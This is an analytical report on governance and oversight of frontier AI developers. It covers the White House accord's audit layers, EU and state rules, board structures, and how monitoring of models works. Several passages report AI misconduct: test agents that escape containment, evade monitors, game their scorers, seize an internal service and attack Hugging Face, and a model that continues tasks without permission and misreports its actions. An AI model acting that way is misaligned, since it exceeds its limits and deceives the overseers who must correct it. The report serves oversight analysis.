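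The accord has four layers of "controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes in order:

| Layer | What the company commits to | What the accord leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways | How many such events a monitor may miss |
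| Internal team | Ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the same people may run the controls and check them |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | Who qualifies, which tests they run and who sees the results |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the people who run and audit the controls, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

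Under the fourth layer, the people who run the controls and the people who audit them would both report to directors, which would close a gap that protected SolarWinds's directors in court. But the second and third layers check only whether controls are "operating as intended", which auditors would call operating effectiveness. Suppose a developer builds a monitor to detect models that connect to outside websites, and a model gets out through a supplier's software instead. The monitor would miss the escape even though it operated as intended. A committee that wants to know about such weaknesses has to ask its auditors to examine the controls' design as well.

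Companies could also keep the third commitment in very different ways. One could hire an auditor to stage 300 escapes from a test environment and count how many trigger alerts, while another could hire an auditor to read the monitoring policy and interview its author. Neither company has to publish the results, so outsiders might not be able to tell these audits apart.

According to The National Law Review, a company that breaks the accord faces no penalty, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

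### Deadlines for December and January

The accord contained no deadlines, but the White House announced several dates after members of Trump's AI task force met company representatives on 3 December. CNA carried a Reuters summary of the White House statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the passage on technical controls at greater length.

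| Deadline | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor models' alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

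The deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. An auditor could help to write those standards, but would then have to judge the company against standards it helped to write. By the end of December, companies only have to announce when the technical controls will be in place, so some may have little to audit at first.

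The commitment on the board committee is the weakest, since companies only "aim" to have the committee meet. At a first meeting in January, directors could confirm that the internal team exists and that the auditor has a contract, but it would be too early to tell whether the controls had worked over a meaningful period. They could still ask for some evidence by then. If the internal team stages 30 varied test events in January and the monitor catches them all, the monitor's miss rate is probably below 10%.

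The statement also describes the external auditor's job as monitoring model safety, whereas the accord describes it as assessing the company's controls. If the auditor monitors the models, somebody else has to check whether the auditor's monitoring works.

OpenAI had already begun on the third layer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November the company named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, and said this supported its commitments under the accord. Some of their work is closer to an audit than the rest. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers, which is close to what the accord describes. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug models during training, which is useful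 but does not give the board assurance.

### A workable structure or self-policing?

The National Law Review defends the accord's basic design. Banks and listed companies already combine management's controls with internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. Regulators know less about frontier models than developers do. Detailed technical rules could soon be out of date, while a requirement to show that controls work might last longer. A board committee also matters because a company can have a strong financial reason to release a model before resolving every risk.

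Research on internal audit suggests that the second layer is practical too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Insiders could then examine the most sensitive information, and outsiders could make the findings more credible. The paper also argues that auditing a company's wider systems and governance gives broader and more lasting coverage than auditing individual models, although testing a model reveals more about its dangerous capabilities.

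Critics mainly object that nothing forces companies to do any of this well. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences of companies' unsafe decisions.

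The voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 give some idea of what to expect. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress a year later on cybersecurity and on testing models by attacking them. Companies still had more work to do on publicly reporting what their models could do and on giving outsiders ways to report problems. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their commitments, only some explicitly said yes. It is unclear how much of the progress the commitments caused, because companies had their own reasons to test their models.

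If the new accord follows the same pattern, companies will make more progress on internal controls than on letting outsiders see the results. The familiar structure also doesn't guarantee that the audits will find problems. Audits of financial controls have legal standards, a public regulator and penalties behind them, all of which the accord lacks. Even with that support, most of the companies in Rice and Weber's study declared their controls effective before correcting their accounts.

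Several of the people who want stricter rules for auditors work for or are linked to firms that sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord needs minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and independent review of their work. Her firm, Schellman, provides accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from rules that favoured accreditation. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Duggan (2026), a partner at EY, advises more active board oversight in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*. EY sells assurance and risk consulting.

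Other suppliers have similar interests. In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, an executive at a data storage company recommends keeping locked-down copies of AI data and logs. He is probably right, because an auditor can't reconstruct what a model did if an attacker has altered its logs. Desai's warning about firms that audit controls they helped design is also valid regardless of who makes it.

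Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which could fill some of the gaps. These meetings may raise antitrust problems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. The companies' lawyers may therefore limit what the companies discuss, even though common tests would make it much easier for a board to compare its company's results with others'.

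The accord is not binding, and a board should not treat signing it as evidence of safety. But it does help directors, because a chief executive who has publicly promised independent audits and a board committee will find it hard to refuse directors the auditor's full report.

### The EU Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed extra binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act puts these duties on the company and does not require a board committee.

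The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how a company can meet its obligations under the EU AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign have to show by other means that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Commitment 8, in the safety and security chapter, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A company can satisfy the main measure by assigning them roughly as follows:

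- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a chief audit executive, with the help of internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones.

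This closely resembles the Three Lines Model with the board above it. Commitment 8 is more specific than the accord about separating the jobs. Under it, the executive who monitors risk can't also be responsible for research or products. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a risk officer could not run many tests on a frontier model.

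The assurance must also cover whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate, including in their design. But Commitment 8 is weaker than the accord on outside checks, because it leaves some room to decide when external assurance is appropriate. It also sets no maximum miss rate and does not prescribe a test of the company's monitors. Other parts of the Code require companies to evaluate their models and safeguards, but a director would still have to ask whether those evaluations included the monitoring.

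The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that departs from commitment 8 has not automatically broken the Act, but it loses the simplest way to show that it complied.

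### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has the most detailed rules on what a company's own people must tell its directors. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it uses outsiders to check whether its safeguards work, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry all this out.

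SB 53 lets the company choose its governance practices and does not require a board committee. It requires the company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but sets no standard that the safeguards must meet. A developer could comply with a modest programme of outside checks, as long as it described the programme accurately.

SB 53's whistleblowing rules require a large developer to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. The developer must share these reports, and its responses to them, with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it doesn't have to share a report with a director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. This gives safety staff a route to the board that managers can't legally block, which SolarWinds's security strategist did not have. It works only if employees notice a problem and report it, so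 it won't reveal a broken monitor that everyone believes is working.

Two other California measures concern the people who check AI systems. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to designate private organisations to certify models, and AB 1405 began as a proposal for a state register of AI auditors. Crowell & Moring describes new California laws from October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation could help with one of the accord's biggest gaps by giving boards somewhere to look up a firm before hiring it. However, a validated auditor can still run a weak test if it and the company agree on a narrow scope.

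New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and it now requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it leaves most decisions about internal governance to developers, and it requires no particular proof that a monitor works.

Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks. Its SB 315 requires companies to arrange annual independent audits from 2028. How much directors learn about monitoring from these audits will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who compares the framework with the company's records can find a test that staff promised but never ran. But the auditor would have to give a monitor something to detect to find out whether it has stopped working.

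Congress could replace this patchwork with a national standard. According to Crowell & Moring, the proposed FRONTIER Act includes internal risk management, strong corporate governance and evaluation by independent outsiders. The accord's signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law "over time". OpenAI went further in June 2026, when it proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). If Congress legislates, the details missing from the accord, especially who may audit and what auditors must test, will matter more to boards than the four layers.

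### Do AI laws strengthen suits against directors?

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Later Delaware rulings on Boeing and Illumina kept the standard for oversight claims high, but neither case concerned AI.

AI statutes could help shareholders by giving them specific violations to allege in a complaint. The cybersecurity suits failed because weak security was usually legal, so Delaware judges treated it as a business risk. A large developer in California now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own safety framework. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

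Suppose a developer commits in its framework to monitoring every training run for models that try to leave their test environment. To save computing power, managers switch the monitor off for half the runs. A safety engineer reports this through the whistleblowing channel, and the directors read about it the next quarter. They decide to leave the monitor off, and a model later breaks into another company's systems during an unmonitored run.

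This would be a strong oversight claim, because the company broke a law and the directors knowingly let the violation continue. SB 53's reporting rule also helps with evidence. The engineer's report would probably be among the board's papers, which shareholders can usually still inspect, whereas the SolarWinds shareholders had no such document.

Now suppose the monitor was on for every run but missed 40% of escapes, and nobody had tested it. The company would have done what its framework promised, at least on a literal reading, and the directors would have had no reason to think anything was wrong. Shareholders would be in much the same position as those who sued SolarWinds. The statutes therefore help most when directors knowingly tolerate a violation. They help much less when a monitor fails unnoticed, unless the framework promises regular tests and the company skips them.

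Companies can also make violations less likely by making weaker commitments, such as "appropriate monitoring" instead of monitoring every run. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Directors who discovered that the monitor was off could therefore comply by weakening the framework. Shareholders would then struggle to show that proper oversight would have prevented the break-in.

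The state fines would give shareholders little to recover. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. The larger losses would come from lost customers, lawsuits and suspended products, and shareholders would have to connect those losses to the violation that the directors ignored.

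California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The case may show how courts treat some of the underlying facts. If the state proves that OpenAI broke a particular law, shareholders elsewhere would have a clearer idea of what counts as a violation. But a company can break the law without its directors knowing, so even a complete win for the state would not settle whether the board acted in bad faith.

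The argument is even weaker for voluntary commitments. A company does not break a law by ignoring the accord or commitment 8, and Illumina's shareholders lost their case partly because the company had violated no valid law. Delaware's rules also don't apply to every developer, since SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is incorporated in Texas.

The accord's committee could strengthen or weaken directors' defense in court. Its existence would help show that the board had tried to set up a reporting system, as SolarWinds's two committees did. But the committee would also receive the external auditor's findings. If an auditor reported that a monitor had missed 12 of 30 staged escapes and that the company was breaking its published framework, directors could hardly dismiss this as a general warning about risk.

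## The boards of the frontier AI developers and their powers

The White House accord asks each company for an independent board committee. Whether such a committee can restrain the company depends on who chooses its members, what they hear about the models, and whether they can stop a training run or a release. OpenAI and Anthropic have built unusual structures for this purpose. At Google, Meta and xAI, one or two people control the parent company. (Nvidia also signed the accord, but it mainly sells chips to the other five.)

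### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. In November 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He returned as chief executive five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

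One of those two, Helen Toner, said in a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said that the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, that Altman hadn't told them he owned the company's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that a law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or security had not caused it. Both accounts could be true, because directors can lose trust in an executive who keeps things from them even if they know of no dangerous product.

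OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last once the staff threatened to leave. They also said very little in public about their reasons. A board that had documented what it had not been told might have kept more support, although employees with a lot of equity would still have had a strong reason to side with Altman.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

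In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also kept a special class of shares that gives its board the sole power to appoint the business's directors, and the power to remove them.

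The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed this change. They agreed not to in return for a list of commitments, which the California Attorney General (2025) set out in a memorandum with OpenAI. Three of them concern safety directly:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.
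- The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- When the business's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

The committee therefore has explicit power to halt a release, but it is less clear whether it can stop a training run. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and stopping a run could count as a measure to reduce a risk, but the memorandum never mentions doing so. The contract behind the approval right isn't public. Power over training matters because a model can do harm before release. OpenAI was still testing its models when they attacked another company in July 2026, so a veto over releases would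 have come too late.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays of models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. The source for his testimony is Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers who have criticised the restructuring. The testimony is the best public evidence that a board committee can slow an AI developer down, but it is not public which models were delayed, for how long or why. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because the delays caused little disruption.

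Under the memorandum, Kolter can attend every meeting of the business's board and its committees. He receives everything that the business's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security. The information he receives therefore depends on what managers tell those directors. If managers don't tell them that a model has escaped from a test environment, the memorandum doesn't entitle Kolter to hear about it automatically.

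The committee can ask for more, as it did before the delays, but it needs to know what to ask for. OpenAI (2025) described an internal Safety Advisory Group that evaluates risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The committee therefore relies heavily on assessments by people who work for the executives it oversees. The business has to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and those resources could pay for independent advice. But as of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the business. The committee's members are part-time directors. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said they cover "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that damage people's mental health.

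The committee is also not fully separate from the business. When OpenAI remade it as an independent oversight body in September 2024, its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman, according to The Decoder. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the business's board. A committee member who also sits on that board may have to both delay a product and review its sales forecast.

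The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring OpenAI to have, by late October 2026, a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named one by early September. It had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description of a body that can veto a release, but he was answering a question about research staff, so it may not be his full view of the committee.

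An advantage of OpenAI's structure is that someone other than a shareholder can enforce it. California's attorney general must receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the largest transactions, and can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. Delaware also secured advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An attorney general could therefore act before a disaster, whereas oversight suits in Delaware are nearly always filed after one.

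### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that the company was worth $2.01 trillion when trading began. The share-offering documents Anthropic published in October contain an unusually detailed plan for who will control the company.

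Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust gives experts in AI and ethics the power to elect most of the board. They advised Anthropic on the design, so they are not neutral judges of it. The trustees vote through a single special share, which pays no dividends and which they can't sell.

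Reports differ on how firm the trust's majority is. Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), which reproduces a report by the broadcaster NPR, says that the trust appoints four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says that the trust elects three directors outright, shareholders elect another three, and the trust nominates the seventh. Appointing or removing the seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

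These accounts are compatible if NPR counted the seventh director as the trust's. The difference would matter if the trust wanted to dismiss the chief executive. It can't do so itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so four of the seven directors would need to vote for the dismissal. If the trust's three directors voted for it and three others voted against, the deciding vote would belong to the seventh, whom the founders' committee had accepted and the trust couldn't replace alone.

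Anthropic's seven co-founders also control the other three seats. They hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and they decide by majority how to cast it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors therefore can't outvote the founders in electing any director.

The founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that in a fight over delaying a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Requiring all seven founders to agree is a safeguard, since any one of them could block the dissolution. But the seven have worked together for years and would all face the same commercial pressure.

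Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither works for Anthropic, which is an advantage, but two people with other commitments can't examine much by themselves. It is unclear whether the committee could stop a training run or a release without the full board. The full board could stop either, because Delaware law gives it authority over the whole business.

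In practice, executives make these decisions first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, links decisions on developing and releasing models to assessments of catastrophic risk. In version 3.0, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the company's risk reports, and the board and the trust then receive them, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. Directors can still object, but they would have to reverse a decision instead of withholding consent. *The Filing* (2026), an anonymous blog post, adds that the trust can request outside reviews of these reports and approve the choice of reviewer. If that is correct, the trustees can check what executives tell them, which may be more useful in an ordinary year than the power to elect directors.

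### Google, Meta and xAI

The other three developers belong to companies controlled by one or two shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The Straits Times reports that the listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive.

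At a company with a controlling shareholder, a committee of independent directors can refuse to approve a release, but the controlling shareholder can replace the directors. Outside shareholders have little influence. Activist shareholders at Meta spent years raising children's safety at annual meetings while the company resisted, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter. A controlling shareholder could stop a dangerous project more easily than anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic, because investors couldn't dismiss him for it, but nobody inside the company could force him to stop one.

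Managers make the day-to-day safety decisions at these companies. Under the framework Google published in February 2025, internal groups such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council review the company's response when a model reaches a warning threshold. The council is made up of employees and is not a committee of Alphabet's board. To settle a shareholder suit about competition law, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Its members could ask about frontier models, but the settlement does not ensure that they will.

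Meta's 2025 framework is stricter on paper than many others. It requires Meta to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" risk level and not to release one at the "high" level. Senior managers, who answer to Zuckerberg, decide which level applies. xAI's 2025 framework relies on employees who "own" particular risks. Neither framework gives a board committee its own veto. Both companies' boards can still intervene under their general powers, but only if managers tell them about a problem.

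### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped its work several times in 2026. In August, it paused some training and evaluation because its GPT-6 Astra model was approaching the "critical" level for cyber-attacks, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

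A few days later, the company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had sometimes continued a task without asking permission and had misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

It is not clear whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered, approved or only learned of any of these decisions. Mint's report and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* both quote Jain, but neither mentions the committee. Journalists may not have asked about it. The committee's final review would normally come late in the process, so managers may have abandoned the release before then.

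OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation into the July attack, which is the committee's only confirmed role. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the company had told the committee about earlier failures to contain its models. In May, staff had noticed agents communicating with each other. If the committee was not told, it could not have used its power to intervene between May and the attack, and if it was told, the public doesn't know what it decided.

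Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Under its policy, executives approve risk reports before directors see them, so executives may also have approved the pause before directors learned of it. This is an inference, and the board or its committee could have been involved earlier.

The September incident also shows that a committee is too slow to stop a training run in an emergency. Boeing's safety committee met within a day of the door plug accident, which was fast for a board, but OpenAI's staff had to act within hours. Directors can instead decide in advance which events require staff to stop a run, and give a named employee the authority to stop it without asking anyone. They can also insist on approving the restart, because restarting is rarely urgent for safety and commercial pressure is likely to be strongest then.

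### Can directors restrain a company in a race?

Sceptics argue that directors who answer to investors won't give up a lead over competitors. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Employees have a similar incentive. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, and each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, employees would lose about $23 billion on paper, and each founder at least $2 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their incentive but not that of the staff, who would probably decide a board fight like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

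Public-benefit status allows a board to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the status gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh the public good against profit. If directors strike that balance badly, only shareholders can sue, and at a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom a model might harm can't sue on this ground. Owners can also abandon the status, as xAI did in 2024.

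Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test of Anthropic's commitment to come when the public benefit becomes costly. OpenAI's rule is better suited to that situation, because its directors are not allowed to consider profit when deciding safety and security issues. A director who wanted to approve a release for commercial reasons would have to justify it on other grounds, and the committee could ask for evidence.

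Trusts and nonprofits go further by letting people with no shares choose the directors. In 2023 Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured clients and investors that a crisis like OpenAI's couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, thought one could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Hadfield's view seems more plausible, because trustees can choose directors who are willing to dismiss a chief executive, and those directors would then have to face the company's staff and investors, as OpenAI's did.

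Under any of these structures, directors who care only about humanity might still refuse to stop development, because they believe a less careful rival would take the lead. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. According to thezvi, the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI.

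Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a stronger promise on the day of the listing, saying the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic would hold back a particular model it thought unsafe but would not slow its research in general. A model that executives think is probably safe and that a rival is about to match is a harder case.

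OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI has not explained how it would decide that a rival qualifies. Its directors would have to give up the company's main business based on that judgement, so the commitment seems unlikely to take effect without considerable preparation.

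The evidence so far suggests that special governance structures can help directors win short delays. Kolter's committee obtained at least two, and a rule that excludes profit from consideration makes a request for delay harder to refuse. No board or trust is known to have imposed a long halt on a frontier developer against its managers' wishes. The closest case was in 2023, when OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive and kept him out for five days.

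### The developers compared

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who oversees safety | What they are entitled to hear | Can they stop a release or a training run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Its chair gets what the business's board gets, and the committee can ask for more | Release: yes. Training: probably, but the 2025 memorandum doesn't mention it |
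| Anthropic | The trust elects three and nominates a fourth, subject to consent; shareholders elect three, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | The board's safety and risk committee; executives under the scaling policy | The board and the trust get risk reports after executives approve them | The full board can stop both; the committee's own power is unclear; the trust can act only through directors |
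| Google | Page and Brin, through just over half of Alphabet's votes | Internal councils of employees | Councils review models that reach a warning threshold; what directors hear is unclear | Managers and Alphabet's full board can stop both |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through about 61% of the votes | Senior managers | Managers get risk assessments; what directors hear is unclear | Managers must stop both at the "critical" level and releases at the "high" level; the full board can intervene |
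| xAI | Musk, through his control of SpaceX | Employees responsible for particular risks | What directors hear is unclear | Managers and SpaceX's full board can stop both |

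## Checking the monitoring of frontier AI systems

A safety committee can halt a release only if someone tells it about a problem. At a frontier AI developer, the first warning usually has to come from software, because the models do far more than staff could watch. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took too long to discover serious incidents, and their accounts show at what point warnings stopped being passed on.

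### What developers monitor

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs or searching the web, instead of only answering questions. Developers monitor both, along with what their models can do and how customers use them:

| What the developer monitors | What the monitor uses | Who receives the alerts |
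| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability during training | Scores on tests of skills such as hacking or biology | Researchers and safety staff, who advise the company's leaders |
| Actions of agents | The agent's written reasoning, actions and network traffic | On-call researchers and security engineers |
| Access to weights | Records of log-ins, changes to permissions and data leaving the network | The security team |
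| Use by customers | Customers' requests and the model's answers | Software that can block the exchange at once, and staff who investigate misuse |

Agent monitoring relies heavily on chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI's monitors search this text for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to get around security. But the text may not always be reliable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because such training could teach a model to hide its reasoning. A board should therefore ask whether the monitors also use evidence that the model doesn't write, such as network records.

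### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, using agents that were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an investigation by the research nonprofit METR with Redwood Research, another research group. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them.

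OpenAI had three chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, an internal service failed and another alert followed. Responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service, so they rebuilt it. The tests resumed two days later.

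Someone at OpenAI noticed the problem each time, but the warnings failed at triage or escalation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were unaware of the message board and its significance, so the directors probably were too. Management could truthfully have told the directors in early July that staff had investigated both alerts and repaired the damage.

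The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. It found out on 20 July while investigating an alert from the day before, according to OpenAI's technical report. That alert concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own network. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the attack. (This could well have happened, since Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.)

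OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests. The company believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI also used what it had learned about the incident to improve its monitors for the investigation. Directors would learn more from a test on incidents the engineers hadn't seen.

Three outside researchers, from METR and Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning in May. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope. The public explanation of why the monitoring failed comes from OpenAI itself, and the company's board could commission an independent review of that failure.

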